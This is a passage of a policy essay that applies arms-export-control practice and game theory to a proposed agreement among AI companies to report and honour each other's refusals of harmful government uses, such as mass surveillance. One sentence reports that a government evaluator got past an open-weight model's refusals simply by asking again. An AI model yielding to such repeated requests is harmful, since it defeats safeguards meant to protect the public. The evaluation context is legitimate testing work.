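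Threatening to end cooperation for good also has a problem. Once a company has cheated, all three lose 10 a round if they carry out the threat, and they could avoid that loss by forgiving the cheat and starting again. If everyone expects forgiveness, the threat deters nobody. A milder punishment may work better if the members would actually carry it out.

Economists have studied arms suppliers in much the same terms. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The arms trade and arms control*, modelled a small number of suppliers who care about both profit and the security consequences of a sale, and asked whether a cartel among them could last. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, argued that suppliers share an interest in restricting supply, but each has an interest in cheating if it can avoid detection. They warned that game theory "has not produced robust predictions" about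 such situations, but identified five things that matter: the payoffs, how short-sighted the players are, how well they can monitor one another, whether their threats are credible, and whether one of them leads.

The historical cases fit the model fairly well. European governments cooperated best with the United States in COCOM when they felt seriously threatened by the Soviet Union, which corresponds to a high h. Alarm over Iraq led suppliers to tighten their controls in the early 1990s, but that alarm later faded. Wassenaar had "little credibility" in 2001 because its members could not count on anyone detecting or punishing a breach.

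Smith and Udis were also doubtful about tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. It depends on seeing what the other player did. If a company wrongly believes a rival has undercut it, it will retaliate, the rival will retaliate in turn, and both will end up selling. AI companies would be prone to this mistake because much of what they sell to governments is secret, and a headline about a contract may leave out which uses it allows.

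Governments have sometimes rewarded restraint instead of punishing sales. The promise of cooperation in space encouraged Russia to comply with the missile regime's restrictions, and the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova so that Iran couldn't buy them. In the model, a payment of more than 70 would stop a company with h = 50 from selling alone. It is hard to see who would pay an AI company that much to turn down a customer, and a payment from a competitor would risk a competition case.

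Smith and Udis also discussed an idea closer to an agreement among AI developers. Wolfgang Reinicke, a political scientist, had proposed that arms firms regulate themselves, as some financial firms do. Smith and Udis objected that there were far too many firms, that the market had no clear boundary, and that the reporting systems of the day could not handle the monitoring. The number of firms is much less of a problem at the frontier of AI, where a handful of companies train the strongest models, but the boundary of the market is still unclear.

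### Suppliers outside the agreement

So far we have assumed that a joint refusal prevents all of the harm. We now add an outside supplier, a capable seller that has not joined and may take the contract, but only if all three members refuse. The expected share of the harm that still occurs after a joint refusal is s, the probability that the outsider steps in multiplied by the share of the harm its product would cause. If the outsider is 50% likely to step in and its product would cause 40% of the harm, s = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

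If all three refuse, each now gets −sh instead of 0. With h = 150, a company that supplies alone still gets −30, so each does better by refusing only while 150s is less than 30, or s is below 0.2. Above that, assurance that the others will refuse is no longer enough, and the members need a promise with a penalty. Once s passes about 0.73, they would rather compete than refuse together, so they have no reason to make the agreement.

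The dividing lines are still 120 and 40, but they apply to the harm a refusal can prevent, h(1 − s). This makes the middle case fragile. With h = 50, an outsider responsible for a tenth of the harm raises the required discount factor from 0.875 to almost 0.94, and one responsible for a fifth removes the shared interest.

Arms exporters have faced outsiders of this kind. In 2002 China was a major supplier and belonged to none of the four regimes, and GAO described North Korea selling missile equipment and expertise to Iran. Refusal can also create new suppliers. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* points out that a buyer denied weapons has an incentive to learn to make them. That buyer may later export them, so s can be small at the time of a refusal and grow because of it.

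American export law calls this problem foreign availability. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies an exporter a licence on national security grounds, the exporter can argue that the buyer will get the goods elsewhere. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, in the version current in June 2026, set four tests. The item must be actually available to the buyer's country, come from a source outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and exist in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, performance and service life, among other things. Exporters can offer foreign catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements as evidence.

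The exporter has 90 days after the denial to apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If the claim succeeds, the government normally approves the licence for those goods, that country and that quantity. The President can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then actively negotiate an end to the supply with the governments of the countries where the goods are available. Similarly, when an outsider is making a refusal ineffective, it seems sensible for someone who intends to keep refusing to try to get the outsider to refuse too.

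The rules also distinguish members from outsiders. For most destinations, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if the buyer could get it only with a licence from a country that runs the same controls in cooperation with the United States. An AI agreement could copy this, so that a proven offer from a non-member might excuse a member from the rule but another member's willingness to sell would not.

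Congress has varied the weight it gives to foreign availability. A 1988 amendment let the government keep unilateral national security controls only on items that were not available abroad, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The current U.S. Code contains a milder statement, that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective".

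In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied the same logic to AI in a rule controlling exports of advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open one, so the threshold would "float upwards" as open models improved, in the words of the National Law Review. The rule is now defunct, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. But the idea behind it is a good one for companies too, because refusing to supply what anyone can download prevents very little.

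Anyone can download open-weight models that are several months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking ability and one from December 2025 in overall ability. In October, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag on cyber at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 now the best open model. Epoch AI had calculated that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since the start of the year.

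These lags allow a rough estimate of s. Suppose a customer wants two years' use of a model as good as today's best, the harm builds up evenly, and the customer can run an open model as well as a vendor could. With a lag of seven months, the customer loses 7 months out of 24, so s is about 0.71. With a lag of four months, s is about 0.83. In the model with h = 150, the companies are barely better off refusing together when s is 0.71, and better off competing when it is 0.83.

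The estimate is probably too high for customers that need the newest model throughout, or that need a vendor's engineers to make it work, and it is too low for tasks that open models can already do. The interior ministry that wanted to rank citizens by their private messages, for example, may not need a frontier model. A no-undercut rule among frontier companies would have the most effect on uses that depend on the latest capabilities, or where a delay of some months would itself matter a great deal.

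Price doesn't protect the refuser either. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with either of the closed models it compared. It put the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, although DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

An American military customer is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks, so the sellers outside the agreement that matter to it are domestic. Some of them offer open models, which a customer that holds the weights can keep using after the supplier objects. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open Nemotron models, which the customer can inspect and modify. An agreement among closed labs also can't count on the government to cover open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber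 risk reportedly leaves them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Sellers who know about outsiders can defend a sale in two ways. The weaker claim is that the sale makes no difference, because somebody else would have made it. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said "They could buy CS gas from the US." The stronger claim is that the sale does good, because the other seller would have been worse. British ministers defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen partly by arguing that the sales gave Britain influence over how the Saudis fought.

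The stronger claim can be right. The philosopher James Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* describes a gunman about to shoot at a terrorist in a crowded market, where any shot will hit too many bystanders to be justified. Anne and Ben can each throw him a gun. Anne's is more accurate, and she has good reason to think Ben will throw his if she doesn't. It seems permissible for her to throw hers, since fewer people will be hit.

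Unlike Anne, sellers rarely have good evidence about everything that matters. Let q be the chance that another seller would supply the buyer if you refused, and w the harm from that seller's sale as a multiple of the harm from yours. Selling reduces the expected harm only if q × w is more than 1. If the other sale would do 1.5 times as much harm but is only 60% likely to happen, q × w is 0.9, and refusing is still better. If selling also has harmful side effects, q × w has to be higher still before selling is better.

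Christensen finds several such side effects in the Saudi case. An extra seller may lower the price, letting the buyer afford more weapons. A seller also gives up the chance to persuade others to stop, and even partial success can help. When Germany halted its sales, British politicians complained that BAE Systems could not fulfil its contracts, because the Eurofighter jet has German parts. Britain's likely replacement was already selling to the Saudis, so British sales added a second government's approval. Christensen concludes that the sales were unjustified, because whatever influence Britain gained from them produced little visible restraint.

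Christensen argues that uncertainty about who would replace Britain counts against ministers, though they might claim it earns them the benefit of the doubt. Britain need only do slightly better than France if France would certainly be the replacement and would impose almost no limits. But if the replacement might be Australia, which might be fairly strict, Britain has to do a good deal more before it can say it has improved matters.

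The weaker claim also takes more evidence than sellers usually offer. Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that the seller has to know what other suppliers would supply, when, how much and at what price, not just that they exist. A British minister who approves an open licence, which sets no limit on quantity, can't know that the sale makes no difference. An AI company that accepts an "any lawful use" clause is in a similar position, because it agrees to uses it hasn't seen and so can't compare them with what a rival would have allowed. OpenAI has a partial answer, which is that it says it can verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines by running its own classifiers, programs that screen how the model is used. If that works on classified networks, OpenAI would at least know what it was supplying.

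The argument that someone else would sell anyway is also weaker when that someone is a competitor in the same position. In the model with h = 150, each of the three companies can truthfully say that if it refused, another would sell. All three sell, and each expects to lose 110, although each could have had 0 if all had refused. A replacement counts in the seller's favour only if its decision doesn't depend on the seller's. Rivals who would refuse if they trusted one another don't meet that condition, and a company that could have proposed a joint refusal but didn't has a weak case for citing them.

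An open-weight model passes this test because it is already on the internet, regardless of what any company decides. It is also plausibly more dangerous. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and nobody can monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on a private system. But those same features appeal to a customer that wants the forbidden use, and an open model is cheaper. Selling that customer a restricted model prevents harm only if the customer values the better model enough to accept the restrictions and gives up the open one. That could happen with a customer whose main need is legitimate and whose dangerous use is marginal. It is much less likely with the interior ministry, which wanted the ranking from the start and would have strong reason to buy the restricted model for its ordinary work and run the open one for the arrests.

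## Defining a refusal and reporting it to the other suppliers

A supplier can't consult about a refusal it doesn't know about, so every no-undercut rule depends on members recording and sharing their refusals. In the European Union, Article 4 of the Common Position imposes that duty, and the User's Guide explains how licensing officials should carry it out. The Council did not change Article 4 when it amended the Common Position in April 2025, but the guide has changed since 2009 in ways that matter to anyone copying it.

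### Which refusals count

Under Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), a denial takes place when a member state has refused to authorise a sale, an export or the signing of a contract "where a sale would otherwise have come about". That condition excludes hypothetical refusals. Microsoft's announcement in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police would not have counted, because the company was stating a policy and did not turn down a particular order.

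The customer's request also has to be definite. In the 2025 guide, the Council of the European Union tells officials to notify a denial when they have refused a written request precise enough to decide on. At a minimum, the request must give:

- the country of destination;
- a full description of the goods, including the quantity and, where appropriate, technical specifications;
- the recipient, and whether it is a government agency, a branch of the armed forces, a paramilitary force or a private person or firm;
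- the proposed end user.

The Council of the European Union explained in the 2009 edition that, without such facts, officials could discuss a request only by relying on assumptions. So a phone call or a short email with general questions didn't count.

A refusal can be reportable long before anyone applies for a licence. Some member states consider a deal only when the formal application arrives, while others tell a manufacturer much earlier whether they would allow it. If only refused licences counted, a government that stopped deals early would have nothing to report. The guide therefore also counts refusals of written applications for permission to start negotiations and of formal enquiries about a specific order. But Article 4 makes this subject to "national procedures", so two governments could turn down the same enquiry and only one of them report it.

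Governments must also notify the others when they revoke a licence, when they have already reported a relevant denial to another export control regime, and when they refuse a deal that another member has refused before. From this last kind of notice, the remaining suppliers learn that two governments have refused. In the model with h = 150, news of a second refusal could raise a company's confidence in its rivals above the two thirds it needs.

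AI companies would have to adapt all of this. An arms manufacturer has to ask its government in writing, whereas an AI company's customer can ask a salesperson, who may say no on a call. An agreement would need to specify who in each company can refuse a request, and it should require that person to put the refusal in writing.

The report would also need a fifth detail, the intended use, which the EU's four don't include. Other suppliers can usually infer the use when a government orders tanks, but they can infer very little from an order for a general-purpose model. The interior ministry could have wanted the same model to draft letters. The description should cover which model the customer wants, whose servers it will run on and which safeguards the customer wants removed. The report should list the end user separately because the buyer may be a contractor, as when Palantir put Claude on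 the military's networks.

A refusal is hardest to define when a company rejects a contract term rather than the whole contract. Anthropic, for example, was willing to keep supplying the Pentagon and refused only two uses. If the definition covered only lost contracts, a company that refused a dangerous use but kept the customer would have nothing to report, and the customer could take that use to a rival. A better definition would count the refusal of a use, provided the customer had asked for that use or would not sign without it. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't specify a use, so in that case the company could record only which restriction the customer had rejected.

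Banning an account is much like revoking a licence. Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 is a good example, because Microsoft knew who the customer was and had evidence of what the unit was doing. But companies with millions of users may ban accounts in bulk, and reporting every ban would make the few important ones hard to find. A sensible rule would be to report a ban only if the company has checked the organisation's identity and a person made the decision. This rule would also exclude a chatbot's refusals to answer particular prompts.

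Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest, after an internal ethics review, resembles a government's refusal to let a manufacturer start negotiating. Nobody knows whether Google would have won, so it is doubtful that "a sale would otherwise have come about". A company agreement should probably still cover such withdrawals, because under one the other entrants would have learned that a competitor had seen a serious problem.

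### Refusals under a stricter policy

Article 3 of the Common Position lets member states keep policies stricter than the common criteria. If a government refuses a licence solely because of such a policy, the Council of the European Union now requires it to notify the others and mention the policy. A government that wants to approve the same deal doesn't have to consult the one that refused, or give it a detailed explanation afterwards. In 2009 the notification was optional. A government could send one "for information only", and it was entered in the database as de-activated.

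The guide doesn't explain the exception, but the reason seems fairly clear. Suppose Germany refuses to license rifles for a foreign police force because it sees a clear risk that the police will use them for repression. France has promised to apply the same test, so Germany's evidence is relevant to France's decision. Suppose instead that Germany refuses because it has decided never to sell rifles to that region. France has made no such promise, and would learn from a consultation only that Germany has a different rule. If such refusals triggered consultation, the strictest member could make all the others justify their ordinary sales.

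If AI companies copied the exception as it stands, nobody would ever have to consult, because the companies have no common criteria and every refusal would rest on the refuser's own usage policy. An agreement needs a short list of uses that all its members accept as grounds for refusal before it can have a consultation rule.

The dispute of February 2026 suggests where such a list might start, since OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the companies would still have to agree on what each line covers. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allows it. If the common criterion covered only illegal surveillance, Anthropic's refusal would fall under the stricter-policy exception, and OpenAI would receive a notice it was free to ignore. A company with a stricter policy than its rivals therefore has a strong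 interest in broad criteria, while its rivals have a commercial reason to want narrow ones.

The word "exclusively" helps the stricter company somewhat, because a single shared ground restores the duty to consult. It also invites abuse, because the refuser writes the notice and could add a shared ground to a refusal really based on a house rule. Asking for evidence on each ground would discourage this but not prevent it.

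Even a notice that doesn't require rivals to do anything has some value, because those that receive it will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about the refusal.

### What a notification contains

The Council of the European Union requires seven pieces of information in a denial notification. The table gives a possible equivalent for AI companies and applies it to the interior ministry from the opening example, with invented details.

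| Required in the EU | Equivalent for an AI company | The interior ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Country of final destination | Customer's country, and where the model will run | The ministry's own country and data centre |
| Consignee and end user | Who signs the contract, and who will use the model | A software contractor, and the ministry's police department |
| Detailed description of the goods, if possible | Model, form of access, safeguards the customer wants removed | A language model without its limits on surveillance |
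| Control list reference | Entry in a shared list of uses | Mass surveillance |
| Stated end use | What the customer said it wanted | Reading private messages and ranking the senders for arrest |
| Reason for denial, by criterion | Shared criterion, company policy or both | Risk of repression |
| Concrete elements behind the decision | Evidence | The ministry's written request, and reports of earlier arrests |

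The criterion identifies the kind of danger the refuser saw, and the concrete elements explain why it saw that danger in this case. In 2009 the Council of the European Union entered a notification in its central database only once the notification contained both. That seems right, because a rival that reads only "risk of repression" has little reason to change its mind.

The list does not include the exporter's name or the price, and in 2009 the manufacturer and the value of the goods were optional. Another government can therefore learn who wanted the weapons without learning whose sale fell through or what it was worth. AI companies should leave out the price too. Hiding the seller's name is harder because the company that sends the notice is the one that lost the sale, so an intermediary would have to remove the name.

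A standard form for reporting refusals is worth the effort. Officials told GAO that before the Wassenaar Arrangement had an electronic system, its members reported denials in so many formats that its secretariat often couldn't compare them. The electronic system made members complete the fields correctly before submitting a report.

### Deadlines, readers and expiry

EU governments once had a month to circulate a denial. Under the 2025 guide, they should do it "without undue delay", which could be shorter or longer than a month. Wassenaar's 2002 rules called for members to report denials of sensitive items within 30 days if possible and 60 at most. For less sensitive items, members had until 90 days after the end of each six-month period, so a member that refused a sale in early January might not report it until the end of September.

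If companies agreed to report a refusal only once it was final, the report would often come too late. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay gives a buyer more than enough time to find another source. The interior ministry needed three weeks to find one. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI had signed before Anthropic's final refusal.

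American officials faced a similar problem because the United States did not report a denial until the exporter had appealed or waived the right to appeal. In August 2002, Commerce Department officials recommended reporting a denial when the government first tells the exporter that it intends to refuse. The State Department suggested circulating a provisional notice, a "denial on inquiry", until the decision was final. An AI company could send other suppliers a provisional notice when it first tells a customer in writing that it won't permit a use, and withdraw the notice if the customer drops the request. However, rivals would then learn about a negotiation that is still going on, which is more commercially sensitive than one that has failed.

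In the EU, member states' governments read each other's notices in an online system run for the Council's working party on arms exports. Under Article 4 they must keep the notices confidential and must not use them "for commercial advantage". Governments can follow that rule fairly easily because licensing officials don't sell weapons, although their ministers may care a great deal about the firms that do. An AI company employs both the people who would read the notices and the sales team, so it would have to give access only to staff who neither sell nor earn commission, and keep a log of who opened each notice.

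A denial triggers consultation for three years. After that, under the 2009 guide, the Council's secretariat de-activated the notice but kept it on file. Governments had to review their notices every year and revoke any that no longer reflected their thinking. A government that approved a deal it had once refused had to revoke its notice. If a refusal had rested only on an arms embargo, the government had to revoke the notice within a month of the embargo's end.

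Three years is too long for some AI refusals. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because current models were too unreliable to run them, and a notice on that ground should lapse, or come up for review, when a much better model appears. A refusal based on how the customer behaves doesn't depend on the model and could reasonably last the full three years. Companies also change their minds. If Google had filed a notice when it decided to leave Project Maven in 2018, the notice would have lapsed in 2021, four years before Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. The duty to revoke would matter most if a company reversed itself within the three years, because it could otherwise keep holding up rivals over a deal it was now willing to take.

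### How well governments reported

The fullest count is from 2002, when GAO found that members of the four regimes had filed 951 denial notifications. Three countries had filed 66% of them. The other 38 members had filed about 320, an average of eight or nine each. The United States reported a large share, but GAO did not name the other leading countries because that information was classified. The regimes had started collecting notifications at different times, so the total can't be used to calculate a yearly rate.

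The share of members that had never filed a notification ranged from 45% in one regime to 65% in another. Officials speculated that some members received few applications for controlled goods or had not refused any. GAO had no access to other countries' licensing records, so it could not tell which governments had nothing to report and which were failing to report. A study of one regime in 2000 had recommended finding out why members filed so few notifications, but GAO saw no evidence that the regime had done so.

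Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group may have reported no refusals because they made none. The group (2026) says that almost all of its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection, so a member that sells nothing to those few states might go for years without a refusal to report. This can't explain the gaps in reporting under the other regimes, which cover different goods and buyers.

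Companies could remove much of the ambiguity by filing a report every quarter, even when they have refused nothing. Each company would report how many requests it had reviewed under the shared criteria and how many it had refused. This would distinguish a company that reviewed 40 requests and refused none from one that reviewed none. A company could still lie, but there would be a written record of the false figures.

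Wassenaar members also filed only about 36% of their notifications on time between 1997 and 2001. The Wassenaar secretariat objected that any analysis would be unreliable until it had finished entering the old notifications in a database, which it expected to do in early 2003. The new electronic system also wasn't working for most members until after this period. GAO couldn't measure lateness in the other regimes because they had set no deadlines, and because some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave the date of the denial while others gave the date they reported it. A company notice should therefore give both dates.

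GAO could check the United States more closely because it had access to American records. It found that the United States had denied 27 licences for goods on the Australia Group's list without reporting the denials to the group. GAO dates the denials to 1996–2001 in one place and 1996–2002 in another. The intended buyers were in China, India, Syria and other countries, and 15 of the licences were for chemicals that could be ingredients for toxic agents.

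The State Department argued that it didn't have to report these denials, because the government had refused the licences for reasons other than preventing the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group's secretariat disagreed and said members should report every denial of a listed item, whatever the reason. The department's argument was weak even by its own standard, because its papers showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 for those chemical and biological concerns. It couldn't explain why nobody had reported them. Five others concerned end users that the United States had named in earlier notifications.

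An AI company would be tempted to make the same argument, since it often has several reasons for turning a customer down. The lawyers may dislike the contract, the policy team may dislike the use, and the engineers may have no time. If only refusals "on grounds of risk" count, the company can call an awkward one commercial and not report it. The secretariat's approach is safer. The company should report any refusal of a use on the shared list and give its reasons in the notice, including any commercial ones. This would also put refusals based purely on price on record, but the other members could see from the reasons given that those refusals weren't evidence of danger.

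Some of this has improved since 2002, when the Australia Group still distributed denials on paper every week and the MTCR did so every month. The State Department took six months to find some of the paper files for GAO, but only minutes to retrieve records from the two regimes with electronic systems. In the EU, the Council's secretariat was still handing out its database on a disc in 2009, at meetings held about every two months. Governments now use the online system.

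Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, concluded from interviews with current and former regime officials that secure electronic systems had resolved some of the problems GAO found. But governments still often withheld information that they thought too sensitive for particular members, and shared it only with close partners. This suggests that better software solved the clerical problem but not the lack of trust between some members. Interviews can't show whether the share of silent members has fallen or whether notices arrive on time more often.

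### Refusals that leave no record

Officials can deny an export informally by discouraging the exporter before it applies. This saves everyone time and keeps a refusal off the exporter's record. But the other members never hear that a worrying buyer is looking for the item, and the buyer can go to one of them next.

Defence companies usually know the export restrictions and don't apply for a licence that they expect a government to deny, according to the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports. The Council publishes the number of denials by destination but warns that a low number doesn't show how strict or lenient governments are towards that destination.

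A published usage policy has the same effect on an AI company's customers. The interior ministry could read that the company forbids mass surveillance and go straight to a rival. The company would then have no request to refuse, and the rival would have nothing to check. The stricter and better known a company's policy is, the fewer refusals it will have to report, so a member's number of notices is a poor measure of its caution. Rivals can learn from the policy what the company would refuse, but not who wanted it.

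A reporting rule can cover a customer who asks a salesperson and hears that the policy wouldn't allow the use, but not one who never gets in touch. The EU's approach of counting a negative answer to a formal enquiry would work here if companies lowered the threshold slightly. When an identified organisation describes a specific use on the shared list and an employee discourages it, even by phone, the employee would fill in a short form. Some sales staff would forget or not bother, but the rule would still catch more refusals than a rule that waited for a signed application. It would also remove a company's easiest way to avoid a notice, which is to settle everything in conversation.

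### How much to tell a rival

A fuller notice helps a rival recognise the same request and judge the danger, but it also reveals more of the customer's business. A bank or hospital that asks about a sensitive use may have a confidentiality agreement with the supplier, and a customer that expects its request to reach all the supplier's competitors may keep it vague. A similar concern arose in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2002, when the United States proposed that members also report the licences they approved and other members worried about revealing proprietary information.

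Companies can tell customers in advance, in the usage policy, that they report refusals on a few named grounds to other suppliers. They could keep the list short enough that it would never affect ordinary customers. Competition law may still limit what one company can tell another about a customer.

Classified requests are harder to report. A company that discloses one may break the law, and the customer decides what to classify. In the EU, a government whose refusal relied on intelligence could tell a government consulting it that the refusal "was based on information from sensitive sources", and the other government would usually not ask for more. A company could similarly report that it had refused a government customer a use in a named category, without naming the agency or programme, if its lawyers agreed that even this was legal. Rivals would then know to ask questions before they signed,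 but they could seldom identify the deal from the notice. The other companies learned about the Pentagon's demands in 2026 because the dispute became public, and they can't rely on that happening again.

A rival might also treat a notice as a sales lead, as a company with h = 50 might in the model. The EU's ban on commercial advantage would be hard to enforce against a company, which could always say that the customer had called first. At the frontier, this risk is probably smaller than it looks, because only a handful of companies sell the strongest models and a determined customer will approach them all anyway. The risk is more serious with smaller or specialised vendors that the customer may not know about, which is a reason to be careful about who receives the notices.

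Members could reduce the risk by sending notices to an intermediary instead of to everyone. The intermediary could possibly be one of the bodies through which AI companies already share information about threats. A company that received a request for a listed use would ask the intermediary whether anyone had refused it, and the intermediary would disclose a refusal only if the requests matched. Rivals that the customer had never approached would not learn of the refusal. The refuser could withhold its detailed evidence until the second company asked for it.

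If companies could look up only their own customers, none of them would see a buyer trying one company after another, so the intermediary would have to watch for that pattern. The nuclear suppliers found it useful to search for such buyers themselves, and American officials showed GAO how they could do so in that group's database. The intermediary would also learn about every live request that members checked, including the harmless ones, so the companies would have to trust it with more information than the EU's governments give one another.

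## Recognising the same deal and consulting before taking it

Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of 5,000 rifles to a foreign police force and notifies the other EU governments. Four months later, a French manufacturer asks its government for permission to sell the same force 4,000 rifles of a slightly different model. French officials will find the German notice in the database, but they have to consult Germany only if the two orders count as the same deal.

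### When two arms sales count as the same

Under Article 4 of the Common Position, a government must consult before it licenses an "essentially identical transaction" that another member has denied within the last three years. The article doesn't define the phrase. The Council of the European Union's 2025 guide tells officials to look in particular at the technical specifications, the quantities and volumes, and the customers and end-users. The guide sets no threshold for any of these, so officials can't calculate whether an order for 4,000 rifles is essentially identical to one for 5,000. A sensible official would probably say it is, because the police could do much the same harm with either number.

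The official may not know the German number anyway. In 2009 the form for notifying a denial made the quantity optional, and the current guide asks only for a detailed description of the goods "if possible". The Council of the European Union sensibly advised in 2009 that a government unsure whether two deals matched should start a consultation to find out. The standard query described the new application as "relevantly similar", so a government could ask without conceding that the deals were the same. The 2025 guide's section on consultation omits this advice and refers officials to further instructions in the online system.

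The guide's list doesn't mention the intended use, but it isn't exhaustive, so officials can take the use into account, and they often need to. In 2008 Britain licensed night vision goggles for Nepalese police serving as peacekeepers in Darfur, despite concerns about the human rights record of Nepal's security forces, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2008* (2009). If the same police had ordered the same number for use in Kathmandu, the two orders would have matched on every listed point, but the danger would have been quite different.

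The three years run separately for each denial. If Germany refuses the police force in 2026 and Italy refuses it in 2028, Italy issues its own notice, and France has to consult Italy until 2031. A buyer can therefore wait out one refusal but will find it harder to wait out several. The Wassenaar Arrangement also uses three years, although its members report only afterwards. Three years is reasonable for rifles, which change slowly, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. If the test compared models, most refusals would stop applying long before the three years were up.

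### How a buyer gets round the test

A buyer who knows the test can split the order. The police force could ask five countries for 1,000 rifles each, and every government would see a request for a fifth of what Germany refused. The EU guide tells officials to compare quantities but doesn't tell them to add up orders placed with different countries.

Banks face the same trick from customers who keep each payment below the amount that triggers an identity check. Draft rules from AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, treat payments as linked if they fall within a set period and closely resemble one another, for instance in source, destination and purpose. An arms or AI agreement could borrow this definition and treat a series of small requests from one end-user as a single request, though this would work only if somebody could see the whole series.

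Splitting an AI contract by task is more worrying than splitting it by quantity. The interior ministry that wanted to rank citizens for arrest could buy transcription from one company, a system that scores messages for hostility to the government from another, and software that matches senders to addresses from a third. No company would have received a request to rank anyone for arrest. An intermediary that saw all three requests might notice the connection, but it would see them only if each company thought its task worth checking, and a company might not check transcription because it looks harmless.

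Another way to get around a refusal is to change the specification. In 2009 the Council wanted notices to include technical parameters where officials needed them to compare two deals, which makes trivial changes easier to spot. But some changes remove the danger. If Germany refused to license an armoured vehicle because of its gun turret, it might have licensed the same vehicle without the turret. Officials should therefore check whether the change affects the reason for the refusal, which they can do only if the notice gives that reason in some detail.

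The buyer can also order through someone else. In 2008 Britain received an application to export radio jamming equipment to Turkmenistan. The Ministry of National Security had ordered it, apparently for a military unit, and said little about how it would be used. British diplomats reported that the Turkmen authorities already used very similar equipment every day to monitor the public. If another country had refused the military unit by name, a search for the ministry might have missed the refusal. It helps that the EU guide lists both customers and end-users, but officials still have to find out who the end-user is.

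### What happens in a consultation

If French officials decide that the rifle orders match, or probably match, they enter a consultation in the EU's online system. In 2009 the query went to the refusing government by diplomatic cable, with copies to all the other members, so every member learned that the police force was still trying to buy rifles and that France was considering the sale. Companies would have to drop the copies, because they would reveal one member's live negotiation to all its competitors.

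Germany then has three weeks to answer. It should explain why it refused, and the 2009 guide called for a "full explanation" of the grounds. If Germany needs longer, it must tell France. Under the 2009 guide the refuser could ask for one extra week, but the current guide sets no limit on the extension. If France hears nothing for three weeks, it may assume Germany has no objection.

France then makes its own decision. The legal commentary *The European Union Export Control Regime of Arms* (Michel and Vella, 2015) stresses that the result of a consultation isn't binding. France must tell the other members its decision within a month of making it. If it grants the licence, Article 4 of the Council of the European Union's Common Position also requires it to give Germany a detailed explanation of its reasoning. Neither Article 4 nor the guide requires France to hold the shipment until Germany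 has received the explanation, so the rifles could arrive first.

| Step | EU guide, 2009 | EU guide, 2025 | Wassenaar, sensitive dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approving | Consult the refuser | Consult the refuser | No duty |
| Time to answer | Three weeks, plus one on request | Three weeks, or longer if the refuser says so | None |
| No answer | No objection | No objection | Does not arise |
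| Telling the other members | Within three weeks of the decision, with brief reasons | Within one month of the decision | Within 30 days of an approval if possible, 60 at most |

Suppose France sends its query on 1 June and approves the sale on 22 June. Germany has those three weeks to argue against it. Under Wassenaar's rule alone, Germany might not hear of the sale until 21 August, when the buyer could already have the goods. Wassenaar's notices also cover only sales to countries outside the arrangement, so a member that refused to supply another member wouldn't learn from them that a third member had approved the sale.

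Article 4 applies only before a government grants a licence. If Germany's notice arrives the day after France has approved the rifles, France doesn't have to consult. The current guide encourages governments to reassess licences when relevant new information appears, but doesn't require it. AI companies could adopt a firmer rule, because they deliver a service continuously and often revise the contract. xAI signed with the Pentagon before Anthropic's final refusal. A rule that applied to renewals and amendments as well as new contracts would have given xAI a reason to consult later.

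### The separate rules for dual-use goods

A general-purpose AI model is more like dual-use goods than a rifle, because most customers want it for civil purposes. The EU controls dual-use goods under a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021). According to Michel and Vella, the 2009 regulation it replaced had its own consultation mechanism for essentially identical transactions.

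Article 6 of the Common Position requires governments to apply the arms criteria and the Article 4 consultation to listed dual-use goods as well, if they have serious grounds for believing that the end-user will be armed forces, internal security forces or similar bodies. Selling a computer to an army can therefore involve a different procedure from selling the same computer to a university.

Michel and Vella thought this was legally doubtful because the Common Position might politically require governments to apply its criteria, but could not legally add them to the regulation's consultation mechanism. The Council of the European Union kept the arrangement when it amended Article 6 in April 2025, and the article still applies "without prejudice" to the regulation, so the doubt probably remains. Companies drafting their own agreement don't have two bodies of law to reconcile, and could copy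 the idea that the same product needs more scrutiny when an army or a security service will use it.

### How long to wait, and what silence should mean

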